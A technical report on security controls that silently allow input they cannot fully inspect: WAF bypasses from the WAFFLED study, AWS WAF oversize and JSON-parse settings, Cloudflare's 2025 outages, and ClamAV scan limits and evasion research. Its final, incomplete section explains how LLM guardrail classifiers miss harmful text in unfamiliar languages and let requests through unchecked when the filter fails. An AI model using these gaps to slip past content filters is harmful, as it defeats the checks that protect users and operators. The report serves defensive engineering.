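HTTP-Normalizer rejected most of the requests in its test instead of repairing them. Rejection is simpler to implement correctly, but it also blocks harmless clients that send irregular bodies. Akhavani and colleagues say they do not blame vendors, who have to consider compatibility, but they maintain that the bypasses can be prevented without much effect on usability. Their evidence is valid request bodies from three test suites, which do not measure how many real clients depart from the standards.

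In a Microsoft support discussion, *How to fix Failed to parse request body, Multipart request body failed*, Azure customers asked about requests that rules 200002 and 200003 had blocked. A Microsoft moderator replied in December 2023 that a block under rule 200002 normally results from how the client sends the request. The moderator said the rule sets were strict by design and that it was normal to create exclusions for rules that cause false alarms, or even disable them. A customer who disables rule 200002 loses a check on unreadable request bodies, including hostile ones.

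### Vendor responses and later changes

Akhavani and colleagues reported the bypasses to the four affected vendors, and all of them acknowledged the bypasses. The researchers published their code and firewall configurations but are withholding sensitive requests until the vendors have fixed the problems.

Google rated the report Priority 1 and Severity 2, classified it as "Insecure by Default" and paid a reward. Google Cloud's *Cloud Armor release notes* record security fixes to its preconfigured rules in February and March 2026, but only for the "canary" versions, while the study had tested the "stable" ones. The notes do not describe what the fixes addressed or mention the study. In July 2026 Google made version 4.22 of the Core Rule Set generally available as a source of rules.

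Microsoft acknowledged the bypasses in version 3.0 of the Core Rule Set, Azure's default during the tests. It told the researchers that it was retiring that version and that its replacement, Default Rule Set 2.1, addressed the vulnerabilities. Under Microsoft's *Ruleset support policy*, customers can no longer create new firewall policies with version 3.0, but existing policies can continue to use it with support until 26 February 2027. Until then, it is eligible only for critical security updates.

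It is less clear how much of the problem Default Rule Set 2.1 solves. Microsoft bases it on Core Rule Set 3.3.2. OWASP CRS's *CRS version 3.3.3 and 3.2.2 covering several CVEs* (2022) announced later releases that fixed partial bypasses involving repeated character sets and misused content headers. Microsoft adds its own rules and updates, so version 2.1 may include equivalent protection. Default Rule Set 2.2, released in February 2026, is based on Core Rule Set 3.3.4, which contains those fixes. Default Rule Set 2.2 also includes rules for request bodies that fail to parse or fail strict multipart validation.

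ModSecurity acknowledged all the reported bypasses in version 3.3 of the Core Rule Set, although the paper describes testing version 3.0. The researchers argue that the choice of rule set had little effect on their results, because the firewalls misread requests before applying any rules. The 2022 fixes and Microsoft's reply suggest that it had some effect. A rule can block a request because its structure is irregular, even if the parser has misread the content. Newer rules may therefore stop some of the 1,207 bypasses, but the study does not show how many.

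Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026), a log of changes to its firewall, does not link any entries from August to October 2026 to the study. In August a new rule against anomalies in request bodies began blocking traffic, but its name refers to HTTP/2, and the researchers used requests in HTTP/1.1, an earlier version of the web protocol.

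In September Cloudflare introduced profiles that learn which fields and value types an application normally receives, and classify requests as conforming or non-conforming. The profiles do not block anything until a customer writes a rule that uses them. In October the company added a field that lists any security detections that reported a failure on a request. The firewall's default behaviour stays the same, but customers can now write a rule to deny those requests.

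## AWS WAF and Cloudflare: requests too large to inspect and the cost of blocking on error

Cloud firewalls also stop reading large requests partway through, as ModSecurity does under ProcessPartial. AWS WAF, the only firewall that WAFFLED found no way to bypass, lets the operator choose how rules that inspect a body, all headers or all cookies handle requests too large to inspect in full. A rule can count such a request as a match, count it as a non-match, or test only the part that AWS WAF received.

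Blocking everything a firewall cannot check can cause outages, as it did for Cloudflare's customers twice in late 2025. Errors in Cloudflare's own software triggered both, and the company has since changed its systems to let more traffic through when a check fails.

### How much of a request AWS WAF reads

AWS WAF works with a host service, such as the content delivery network CloudFront or an Application Load Balancer, which spreads requests across several servers. The host receives each request and sends AWS WAF only the contents within certain limits. For example, AWS says the host sends at most 200 headers, so if a request has 205, AWS WAF cannot inspect the last five. If AWS WAF allows the request, the application receives all of it, including the parts AWS WAF could not inspect.

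| Part of the request | Host service | Inspection limit |
|---|---|---|
| Body | AppSync | 8 KB |
| Body | Application Load Balancer | 8 KB by default, up to 64 KB |
| Body | CloudFront, API Gateway, Cognito, App Runner, Verified Access, Bedrock AgentCore Gateway | 16 KB by default, up to 64 KB |
| All headers | Any | 8 KB or 200 headers, whichever comes first |
| All cookies | Any | 8 KB or 200 cookies, whichever comes first |

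AWS's *Baseline rule groups*, in the documentation for its China regions, gives the load balancer's maximum as 64 KB. Other AWS pages describe 8 KB as a fixed limit for load balancers, so operators should check which applies to them. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, a newer addition to the list, connects AI agents to tools and other services, so these limits now apply to some agent traffic.

In March 2024 AWS doubled the default body inspection limit from 8 KB to 16 KB for four services, including API Gateway, and applied the new default to existing configurations at no extra charge. Customers using those services or CloudFront can raise the limit to 64 KB in 16 KB steps, but AWS charges extra for inspecting any body larger than 16 KB.

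AWS WAF does not support body inspection for gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call one another. It skips the body rules for gRPC requests and applies the other rules.

### Continue, Match and No match

The setting for oversize content has three options. If L is the inspection limit and a body is longer than L, the rule's result is:

```
result = the rule's test on the first L bytes   under Continue
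         true                                   under Match
         false                                  under No match
```

The AWS console requires operators to choose how to handle oversized requests, but the programming interface does not, and its reference page, *Body*, gives Continue as the default. A team that sets up its firewall with scripts can therefore end up inspecting only part of an oversized request without anyone having chosen that. The body rules in AWS's own managed rule groups also use Continue.

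AWS illustrates the options with a 9,000-byte body and a rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in a web page for other people's browsers to run. The example assumes an 8 KB limit, which is 8,192 bytes, so the last 808 bytes are out of reach. If the rule blocks on a match and no other rule applies, the outcomes under default allow are:

| Setting | Attack in the first 8,192 bytes | Attack only in the last 808 bytes | No attack |
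|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Block | **Allow** | Allow |
| Match | Block | Block | Block |
| No match | **Allow** | **Allow** | Allow |

Match stops both attacks, but it also stops the harmless request, because the rule no longer tests anything except size. No match is the weakest option here because it lets through even the attack that Continue would have found. It could still make sense for a deny rule if a separate rule already blocks oversize requests.

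For an allow rule in a firewall that blocks by default, the safe choice is the opposite, No match. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows requests whose headers have specific contents. Match would make the rule allow every request with oversize headers, whatever they contained. AWS therefore advises No match, which leaves the request to the default action and so blocks it.

| Setting | Deny rule, default allow | Allow rule, default deny |
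|---|---|---|
| Continue | Blocks if the first part has forbidden content | Allows if the first part has the permitted content |
| Match | Blocks every oversize request | **Allows every oversize request** |
| No match | **Allows every oversize request** | Blocks every oversize request |

An operator who remembers Match as the strict setting could make a serious mistake by copying it into an allow rule. Operators need similar care with require rules, which they can write in AWS WAF as block rules with a negated condition. The negation reverses the result, so No match is the setting that blocks.

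### Blocking oversize requests first

AWS generally advises operators to allow the large requests their site needs with specific rules and block all others. The blocking rule compares the size of the body, headers or cookies with the inspection limit, uses Match for oversize content, and runs before any other rule that inspects the same part of the request. Operators cannot change how a managed rule group handles oversize content, so they need a separate rule like this to cover those groups too.

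AWS's managed core rule set includes a rule that blocks bodies over 8 KB, and this threshold does not rise with the inspection limit. If an operator pays for inspection up to 64 KB, the rule still blocks a 20 KB body until someone overrides it.

An AWS article describes one way to exempt an upload page from the size limit. The operator sets the managed size rule to label large requests instead of blocking them, then adds a rule that blocks labelled requests unless they are for that page. The other managed rules can still test the first part of each upload. However, the article also suggests reducing false positives by setting every other rule in the group to count matches without blocking. Doing so would leave the operator with a size limit but no rules from that group that block requests based on their content.

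In comments under the article, two customers reported getting stuck on the instructions. One of them instead placed a rule allowing the legitimate request ahead of the managed rules, so those rules never test it.

Logs are of limited help in finding attacks that got through, because AWS WAF does not log request bodies, whether or not it finds an attack in the part it inspects.

The size settings also don't prevent partial inspection that has other causes. HTTP/2 divides a body into frames, and in June 2026 AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-13762 and CVE-2026-13763* (2026) that AWS WAF could inspect only part of some bodies sent in several frames. AWS fixed the problem for CloudFront, but customers with load balancers have to change a setting that AWS introduced in May.

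That setting makes the load balancer collect enough frames before inspection starts. AWS recommends it for most uses, but inspection still starts immediately by default. Some streaming applications expect a reply before the client has finished sending, and waiting for more data could make them time out.

### JSON bodies that AWS WAF cannot parse

An AWS WAF rule can test a body as plain text or as JSON. For JSON, the firewall first parses the body and extracts the elements to inspect. AWS lists invalid characters, duplicate keys and truncation among the reasons why parsing can fail. Another setting controls what happens then:

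| Setting | What the rule does after a parse failure |
|---|---|
| None (default) | Tests the content up to the point of the error |
| Evaluate as string | Tests the whole body as plain text |
| Match | Counts as true |
| No match | Counts as false |

By default, if an AWS WAF deny rule hits an error while evaluating a request, it checks only the content before the error. If that content is harmless, the rule does not match and the request can reach the application. ModSecurity's rule 200002 would refuse a request when its parser reported an error like this. An AWS WAF operator can get the same result by choosing Match as the deny rule's error setting.

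Truncation is one of the listed errors, so a JSON body cut off at the inspection limit may also trigger this setting. An operator should test the two settings together.

According to AWS's *JsonBody*, the fallback applies only when the parser reports an error. AWS warns that the parser does not fully validate JSON. It accepts some bodies with missing or extra punctuation, and the rules may then miss some of their elements, whatever the fallback setting. AWS recommends that the application validate the JSON it receives and handle invalid JSON itself.

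If a request lacks the part that a rule inspects, the rule usually does not match. For some rules, the operator must choose a fallback for this case. These include rules on a client's TLS fingerprint, a value computed from how the client opens an encrypted connection. The managed core rule set also has a rule that blocks requests with no User-Agent header, which normally identifies the client's software.

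### When AWS WAF does not respond

If a load balancer gets no response from AWS WAF, it returns an error and does not forward the request, according to AWS's *Integrations for your Application Load Balancer*. Operators can choose to fail open instead. If they don't, an installation set to default allow and Continue refuses every request when the firewall is unreachable, but lets through the uninspected end of a large request when the firewall is working.

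AgentCore Gateway likewise blocks requests by default if AWS WAF is unreachable or times out. AWS recommends failing open only where availability matters more than security and other security controls are in place. AWS provides separate counts of requests blocked by the firewall's rules, requests refused because the firewall was unreachable, and requests forwarded without evaluation. None of these counts would show how often AWS WAF inspected only part of a request it allowed.

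AWS's *firewallFailOpen*, which covers a separate firewall for domain name lookups, describes the choice of whether to fail open (allow traffic on error) as one between security and availability. AWS WAF customers in Ireland faced the same choice in November 2020, when the service's error rates rose. According to IsDown's *Elevated WAF Error Rates* (2020), a third-party copy of the status messages, AWS told affected customers that they could switch their load balancers to fail open.

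### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, so an error in its software can make many unrelated sites unavailable at once. Cloudflare (2025) traced the November outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. A query then began returning duplicate rows for a file used by Bot Management, a service that estimates whether each request comes from a person or a program. The file lists the traits, or features, that the service's machine-learning model considers.

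Cloudflare's newer proxy, the software that handles customers' traffic, reserved memory for at most 200 features. It normally used about 60, but the faulty file contained more than 200. The code did not handle the resulting error and crashed, so visitors whose traffic depended on the bot module received error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, also observed server errors, which it distinguished from network connection problems.

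The failures began at about 11:20. Core traffic was largely flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06. Cloudflare's later resilience plan, *Code Orange* (2025), puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, which is shorter than the original report's timeline suggests. Cloudflare didn't say what percentage of traffic was affected, but it called this its worst outage since 2019 and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic.

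The older proxy gave every request a bot score of zero instead of returning errors, so customers with rules to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing. Deny rules could match this score, whereas the error in the mail example at the start of this report produced an empty field that no deny rule matched.

Other Cloudflare products reacted differently to the same incident. Access, which checks people's identity before they reach an application, showed an error page whenever authentication failed and let nobody through unchecked. Email Security lost a source of sender reputation data but continued to deliver mail, with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on Email Security customers.

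### The outage of 5 December and the larger body limit

The second outage began while Cloudflare (2025) was raising the limit on how much of a request body its firewall held in memory for analysis, from 128 KB to 1 MB. The new limit matched the default maximum in applications built with Next.js, a framework based on React. A critical vulnerability in React Server Components, a widely used web technology, had become public that week.

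The outage resulted from a change made during the gradual rollout of the larger limit, not from the limit itself. Engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the new size, so they switched it off through a system that sends configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. That change disabled a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. Cloudflare had never used this mechanism to disable that kind of rule. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule but still looked for its results, found none and returned an error for the entire request.

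The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Only sites that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules went down. The newer proxy did not have the bug.

Cloudflare later went back to limits of 128 KB for Enterprise customers and 8 KB for the Professional and Business plans, but kept 1 MB for the free plan. According to Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025), the larger limit had caused a surge in false positives, particularly in the managed rules and Cloudflare's version of the Core Rule Set. Longer inputs give patterns more chances to match harmless text. Raising an inspection limit may therefore require retuning the rules, in addition to more memory and time.

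When a body is too long, Cloudflare sets a field to show that the rules received a truncated version. Customers on a lower limit can write a rule that denies requests with this field set.

### What Cloudflare changed

After the December outage, Cloudflare said it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems. If a configuration file was corrupt or out of range, the software would log the error and either return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it. The company also expected some services to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

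The wording suggests that nobody had deliberately chosen to fail closed. In both outages, the code was written for valid input and did not handle anything else. The outages are therefore weaker evidence against a deliberate policy of blocking on error, but the effect on visitors was the same as if Cloudflare had adopted one.

On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented the two outages. Its systems now fall back to the last known good configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". Where that is impossible, product teams have decided case by case whether to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced functionality is better than no service. If Bot Management received an unreadable file today, it would keep using the old one and fail open only if the old one was unavailable.

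Failing stale, or continuing to use the last working version, avoids much of the usual trade-off. Cloudflare refreshes the bot file every few minutes, so the previous version would probably have detected bots almost as well. But this works only when the fault is in something the control can replace, so it doesn't help with an unreadable request, which has no earlier version.

Cloudflare also began releasing most configuration changes gradually and reversing them automatically if problems appear. AI reviewers check code against new rules that require services to confirm that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. The May report describes decisions by Cloudflare's own teams and does not mention the choice promised to customers. Cloudflare provided part of that choice in October 2026, when it added the field for failed detections.

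### Who bears the cost

A false block affects a visitor and the site's owner immediately. The visitor cannot pay or upload a file, and the owner loses business and complains to the vendor. AWS has a help page for customers whose legitimate uploads are blocked by its firewall. A request that the firewall silently allows harms the owner and users only if it contains an attack and the application is vulnerable to it. They may discover the damage much later and never connect it with the firewall.

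Vendors therefore hear much more about false blocks than about attacks that get through unnoticed when they choose default settings. Cloudflare's false positives were visible enough to make it reverse the 1 MB limit, but attacks beyond the old limit produced no comparable signal.

A simple comparison shows when blocking is worthwhile. Let p be the share of affected requests that contain an attack the application would not withstand, H the harm from one such attack, and B the cost of refusing one harmless request. Blocking costs less when:

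```
p × H > (1 − p) × B
```

For oversize requests, B is close to zero on a login page, because an ordinary login is short, and much higher on a page for uploading documents. AWS's advice to block large requests except where a site needs them follows from this difference.

An outage of the control itself affects all of the site's traffic. In the earlier example, 100 requests in a million were hostile. Even if all 100 would succeed, blocking everything would be worthwhile only if one attack did at least 9,999 times as much harm as one refusal. For an online shop with a reasonably secure application, that favours failing open for a short time. An identity check such as Access is different, because without it anyone might reach an internal application, and both p and H could be much larger.

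Attackers can also change p. They decide how large a request is and whether it parses, so if the firewall allows content it hasn't read, they have a reason to put their attacks there. They could not decide when Cloudflare would produce a faulty configuration file. This difference is a good reason to block when an individual request causes the error but keep traffic moving when the control itself has a fault. AWS's defaults are roughly the opposite, since they refuse all traffic when the firewall is unreachable but allow a large request if its first part looks harmless.

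The argument for failing open is weaker if an attacker can cause the fault. If the normaliser that Handley and colleagues described failed open, an attacker could overload it to switch off the protection.

Long outages can also lead people to bypass a control. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including whether anyone had made emergency routing changes or set up new services "just for now", and whether those changes had become permanent. Routing a site's traffic around its firewall to get back online is a manual way of failing open, and it lasts until someone reverses the change.

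## Malware scanners and files they cannot read in full

Malware scanners also have inspection limits, but they must do more than a web firewall before they can apply a rule. A file can contain layers of nested files, any of which may be compressed or encrypted. A mail server or upload service usually passes each file to a scanner and delivers it unless the scanner reports malware. "Nothing found" can therefore mean either that the scanner read the whole file and it was clean, or that the scanner did not read all of it.

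### From file to verdict

*Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes the steps that scanners share. The scanner first infers the file's type from its contents, because the type determines how to parse the file and which signatures to apply. A signature is a pattern that identifies known malware and works as a deny rule. The scanner then unpacks archives, puts formats such as HTML into a standard form, and picks out the parts most likely to hold malicious code. Finally, it compares those parts with the signatures and reports the result.

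Each step depends on the one before, so an early error can prevent any signature from matching. If the scanner infers the wrong file type, it may skip unpacking and apply the wrong signatures. If unpacking fails, it may compare the signatures with compressed data, which looks nothing like the original malware.

The command-line program of ClamAV, a free scanner maintained by Cisco, returns one of three codes. Its manual, *clamscan*, defines 0 as no virus found, 1 as a virus found, and 2 as an error. A gateway that delivers files on 0 and holds them on 1 or 2 blocks on errors but allows files that no rule matches. ClamAV has no code for a file that it read only in part.

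### ClamAV's limits and what it reports

The manual for ClamAV's background scanning service, ClamAV's *clamd.conf*, gives these default limits:

| What the limit covers | Default |
|---|---|
| Size of a single file, including each file inside an archive | 100 MB |
| Total data scanned for one input file | 400 MB |
| Levels of nesting, such as an archive within an archive | 17 |
| Number of files in one archive or document | 10,000 |
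| Scanning time | 120 seconds |

The total includes the archive and its contents. A 90 MB archive of four 80 MB log files counts as 410 MB, so it exceeds the limit even though no single file does. The limits protect the scanner, because a small archive can expand into an enormous amount of data. According to the manual, removing some of these limits may cause "severe damage to the system".

Files over the size limit are "skipped and assumed clean", according to the *Scanning* chapter of ClamAV's online documentation. The Linux distribution openSUSE added a note to its copy of ClamAV's *clamscan* page explaining that scanning stops at the limit and the program marks the file "OK". The note gives older limits of 25 MB and 100 MB, but the option list on the same page has the current ones. The scanning service does not log clean files by default, so a skipped file may leave no trace in its log.

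The AlertExceedsMax option changes this, but it is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, ClamAV reports an oversized file as "FOUND", with a name beginning "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded" in place of a virus name. Separate options raise alerts for encrypted files, broken executables and broken images, and these are also off by default.

AlertExceedsMax may not cover every limit. ClamAV's description of the option lists file size, total size and nesting, and release notes also mention alerts for the number of files. The description does not mention the time limit or several limits for particular formats, such as the one that leaves HTML files over 40 MB unscanned. An administrator who relies on the option should test which limits trigger an alert.

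The scan result can also depend on how a gateway passes a file to ClamAV. If the service opens a 150 MB file from disk, the file exceeds the size limit and the default result is "OK". If the gateway streams the contents instead, the service closes the session at 100 MB, and the gateway has an error to act on. The manual recommends setting the streaming limit to match the mail server's maximum attachment size. That deals with large attachments, but a small one can still exceed the limits on nesting or unpacked size.

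### The 2012 tests of 36 scanners

Jana and Shmatikov tested how easily scanners misread files. They used VirusTotal, a free service that checks a file with many scanners at once, and five simple viruses that the scanners already knew. They left the viruses undisguised and changed only the metadata around them, much as the WAFFLED researchers later did with web requests. They counted a flaw when a scanner detected the virus in the original file but missed it in the modified one, and at least one ordinary program or operating system still processed the modified file correctly.

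The paper lists 45 flaws, 21 that allow "chameleon" attacks and 24 that allow "werewolf" attacks. In a chameleon attack the scanner misjudges the file's type, and in a werewolf attack it gets the type right but misreads the structure. All 36 scanners had flaws of both kinds, and one werewolf flaw affected 35 of them. The paper also states that some attacks evaded all 36, but its tables do not list any that did.

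In at least one of these flaws, scanners treated an error as a non-match. Several scanners, including ClamAV, failed partway through decompressing a type of help file and declared the file clean. Some scanners could not open certain formats at all. Of 11 archive formats the researchers checked, the best scanner supported six and one scanner supported none.

A scanner could refuse every malformed file, but Jana and Shmatikov expected this to cause too many false positives. They cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows executables in circulation don't follow the format's specification. PDF has no universally accepted definition of a valid file. Unlike multipart bodies, many file formats lack a definition that legitimate software follows.

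The alternative is to read each file as its recipient's software would. A mail gateway doesn't know which program that will be, so for n possible programs it would have to examine everything that any of them might extract:

```
content to scan = P₁(x) ∪ P₂(x) ∪ ... ∪ Pₙ(x)   if any program can read x
                  error                          otherwise
```

Here Pᵢ(x) is what program i extracts from file x. The scanner would need to reproduce every program's bugs and keep up with every update, which Jana and Shmatikov considered unrealistic. They also thought that normalising files would work only for the simplest formats, because a scanner has to parse a file correctly before it can rewrite it.

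They saw more promise in scanning on the recipient's computer, where the scanner can examine files directly once someone extracts them from an archive. In their test, ClamAV caught a virus after extraction from a malformed archive but missed one in a Word document, because it still had to parse the document. They suggested that applications could parse files in a low-privilege component and pass the results to a scanner. Sharing code with the program that opens the files also helps. ClamAV resisted two of the archive flaws because it used essentially the same decompression code as that program.

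### What has changed since 2012

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 programs and libraries that read ZIP files, written in 19 programming languages. Almost any two of them could read the same file differently. The researchers sorted the ambiguities into 14 types, ten of them new, showed that some could get attachments past secure email gateways, and proposed seven mitigations. Gmail and two other email providers paid the researchers rewards, and the developers of LibreOffice, the Go language and Spring Boot received CVE numbers for related flaws.

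A gateway can also parse the message incorrectly before it reaches the attachment. The study *Inbox Invasion* tested seven email programs and the attachment detectors of 16 email services. It found 19 new ways for malware to avoid detection, and every service and program was affected by at least one. Google and Apple were among the providers that acknowledged the findings.

Some scanners now use machine learning to infer a file's type. Gmail uses a model called Magika to help route attachments to specialised scanners. Google says Magika reduced the share of unidentified files to 3% and allowed specialised document scanners to check 11% more files. But Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that small changes to a file could make the model choose the wrong type, which sent the file to a scanner for another format.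 With Gmail's permission, they confirmed that malware could pass through the entire system this way.

This is the type error of 2012, now made by a statistical model. The model returns an answer even when it is wrong, so nothing downstream has an error to act on. Nasr and colleagues developed a version that is much harder to mislead, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. The researchers do not consider the problem fully solved. They aimed to make the model strong enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system.

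*The Mimic Octopus* (Gazick, 2025) examines phishing campaigns that send deliberately corrupted documents and archives. Scanners and email filters miss the contents, but common programs such as Microsoft Word and WinRAR can repair and open the files.

### The 2026 dispute over malformed ZIP headers

*Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives* (2004), a software vulnerability note from the US-based CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), warned that scanners which rely on archive headers may fail to detect malicious contents when those headers are damaged.

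On 9 March 2026 it published a note about a similar problem that Christopher Aziz had reported. If a ZIP file's header misdescribes how its contents are stored, a scanner that trusts the header may fail to decompress them and so never analyse them. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) reported that about 60 of 63 common antivirus products missed malware hidden this way in tests about a week after disclosure. Malwarebytes, itself an antivirus company, added that several researchers disputed the problem's CVE number.

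On 24 March, CERT/CC retracted its claim that the problem was a vulnerability. Its revised note, *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026), explains that CERT/CC had believed standard Windows and Linux tools could open these files. Further tests showed that those tools fail with an error and that only a custom program can recover the contents. CERT/CC now calls the technique an obfuscation method that does not meaningfully cross a security boundary.

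It had contacted 29 vendors in January, including Microsoft, Google, Sophos and Trend Micro. Only Cisco provided a statement, which confirmed that ClamAV cannot scan such files but called this "a hardening suggestion" for future releases, not a vulnerability. The note lists every vendor's status as "Unknown". The release notes for the three ClamAV releases from July to November 2026 list no change that addresses this behaviour.

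The retraction, like WAFFLED, disregards input that ordinary software cannot read. This is a reasonable test of severity, because an attacker who can already run a custom program on someone's computer has many other ways to hide malware. The corrupted files that Gazick studied, however, open in software people already have.

A result of "nothing found" is wrong for a file that the scanner failed to decompress. CERT/CC continues to advise vendors to consider alerting on malformed headers, and it warns users not to use third-party or custom unzipping tools to install malicious content. Alerting should do little harm, because ordinary programs cannot open these archives and a gateway that holds one is unlikely to deprive anyone of a usable file.

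Flaws that stop a scanner receive a different response. *CVE-2026-20338* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a ClamAV flaw that let a ZIP file crash the scanning process. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and ClamAV's developers fixed it in August. An administrator can see a crash, unlike a wrong "OK", and a gateway can refuse mail until the scanner restarts.

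Reading more kinds of damaged files would also add risk, because a more tolerant parser gives attackers more code to target. The ClamAV release notes (2026) list 25 numbered vulnerabilities fixed in versions 1.5.3 to 1.5.5, nearly all in code that parses or unpacks files. Some dated from 2004 or 2005. Several let a file evade the scanner's limits and use up storage or processing time. This risk is a reason to report an unreadable file instead of always trying harder to read it.

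### A separate verdict for unread files

A gateway can handle these files by adding a third verdict, "could not scan", and sending them to quarantine. With ClamAV, that means turning on the relevant alerts and sorting the results by name:

| What happened | Default result | Result with alerts on | Gateway action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV read the file and no signature matched | OK | OK | Deliver |
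| A signature matched | FOUND | FOUND | Block |
| The file exceeded a limit, and nothing matched in the part ClamAV read | **OK** | FOUND, with a limit alert | Quarantine |
| The file was encrypted, and nothing readable matched | **OK** | FOUND, with an encryption alert | Quarantine or apply a site policy |
| The scanner failed | Error | Error | Hold and scan again |

ClamAV uses "FOUND" for both malware and files it could not read in full, so the gateway has to read the alert's name to tell them apart. According to openSUSE's note, a limit alert does not imply infection, and other software must be able to handle it. A script that deletes every file with an alert would also delete large, harmless files. ClamAV's documentation calls automatic deletion "generally a terrible idea" in most settings because of false positives, and recommends moving or copying files instead.

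Limit alerts can be frequent. In October 2024, a customer of the mail server MDaemon reported on its support forum that about 40 to 50 messages a day "could not be scanned" on a server with about 60 active users (*messages quarantined for clamav heuristicslimitsexceededmaxfilesize and heuristicslimitsexceededmaxrecursion*). Most of the messages were under 1 MB, and the example in the post had exceeded the nesting limit. If nearly all such messages are harmless, whoever reviews the quarantine will probably start releasing them without looking closely.

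Some alerts come from faults in the scanner. In version 1.5.1, ClamAV (2025) fixed an error in how it recorded the files in a ZIP archive. The error had caused alerts about the number of files, which only sites that had turned on limit alerts would have seen.

Raising the limits reduces the number of alerts. The UK government's developer documentation, in *local virus scanning with clamav*, gives a command that turns on limit alerts and allows 35,000 files, 500 MB per file and 2,000 MB in total. The developers had raised the file limit until the alert for one example stopped. This approach keeps the alert as a safeguard while fitting the limits to the files a service receives.

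However, higher file-size limits require more scanning time. NetApp's *vscan timeouts occur when max-file-size is set too high*, a support article for its storage systems, warns that a scanner may not finish before the timeout. The resulting error can block users from large files that a lower limit would have silently exempted from scanning.

Higher limits do not help a scanner read encrypted attachments, because it cannot decrypt them without the password. Criminals rely on this. *From Cracks to Crooks* (2025), a study of malware distributed through YouTube, found that they typically put the malware in a password-protected archive and gave the password in the video's description or a pinned comment. They also inflated files beyond the upload limits of some scanning services.

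Banks, clinics and payroll offices have good reasons to encrypt attachments, but a scanner cannot read the contents to tell their files from a criminal's. Quarantining all of them delays legitimate mail and leaves reviewers with little evidence to judge the files by, since they usually have no password either. ClamAV has separate alerts for encrypted archives and encrypted PDFs, so a site could hold archives but deliver PDFs. It could also make exceptions for known senders, but each exception allows some files through unread.

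A site that delivers encrypted files can scan them again on the recipient's computer, after the recipient enters the password and extracts the contents. ClamAV can do this on Linux, but by default it only notifies the user when it finds malware. It blocks access to the file only if an administrator has turned on prevention mode.

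## Content filters and guardrails for language models

A guardrail's classifier can compute a score for any text, even in a language it was not trained on, so it often has no error to report, whereas a malware scanner can report that it failed to open a file. If the score is too low to trigger a block, the guardrail allows the text as it would an ordinary question.

The service that runs the classifier can fail, for instance when it is overloaded. Azure OpenAI's filter then lets the request through unchecked, while some other products block it.

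### From a score to a decision

A guardrail blocks a text if its classifier's score for that text reaches a threshold, and otherwise allows it. Most guardrails score several categories of harm separately and block the text if any score reaches its threshold. Any score below its threshold counts as a non-match. A recipe and a threat in an unfamiliar language might both score 0.01, the recipe because the classifier has learned that recipes are harmless, and the threat because nothing in it resembles the threats in the training data.

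Commercial services often sort scores into a few levels. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, rates text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft, it blocks text rated medium or high in both prompts and responses by default and allows the rest.

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, lets customers set a filter strength for each category. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists what each strength does with the classifier's four levels of confidence that a text is harmful:

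| Filter strength | Blocks | Allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything |
| Low | High confidence | None, low and medium |
| Medium | High and medium | None and low |
| High | High, medium and low | None |

Azure's levels describe how severe the content is, whereas Bedrock's older filters rate how likely it is to be harmful. A newer Bedrock interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, returns a score from 0 to 1 and leaves the decision to the customer. HKU SPACE's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), a copy of an AWS article, explains that the interface's content score measures severity, not the model's certainty. Customers who switch from the older filters therefore need to choose new thresholds. Scores for personal data do measure confidence. They take only six values, in steps of 0.2, so thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 have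 the same effect.

AWS also updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, and an update could change a text's score enough to move it across an unchanged threshold. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* recommends that customers keep testing.

### What a lower threshold costs

Take the earlier example of a site with a million requests a day, 100 of them hostile. Suppose its guardrail performs as follows (the figures are invented):

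| Threshold | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 10,000 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 25 more harmful texts and blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 36 for each extra catch. Lowering it again, to 0.2, blocks 900 more harmless texts for each extra catch. This second step is worthwhile only if missing one harmful text does at least 900 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one.

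Now suppose the last five harmful texts are in a language the classifier was not trained on, and each scores 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 would catch them, but it would also block most ordinary questions. Moving the threshold helps with texts that get borderline scores, but does very little for texts the classifier cannot score reliably.

### When the check fails or times out

If Azure OpenAI's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The caller receives status 200, the web's code for success, along with an error in a field called content_filter_results. That field distinguishes an unfiltered response from one that passed:

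| What happened | Status | Signal to the application |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | An error with the code "content_filter" |
| The filter blocked the response | 200 | A finish reason of "content_filter" |
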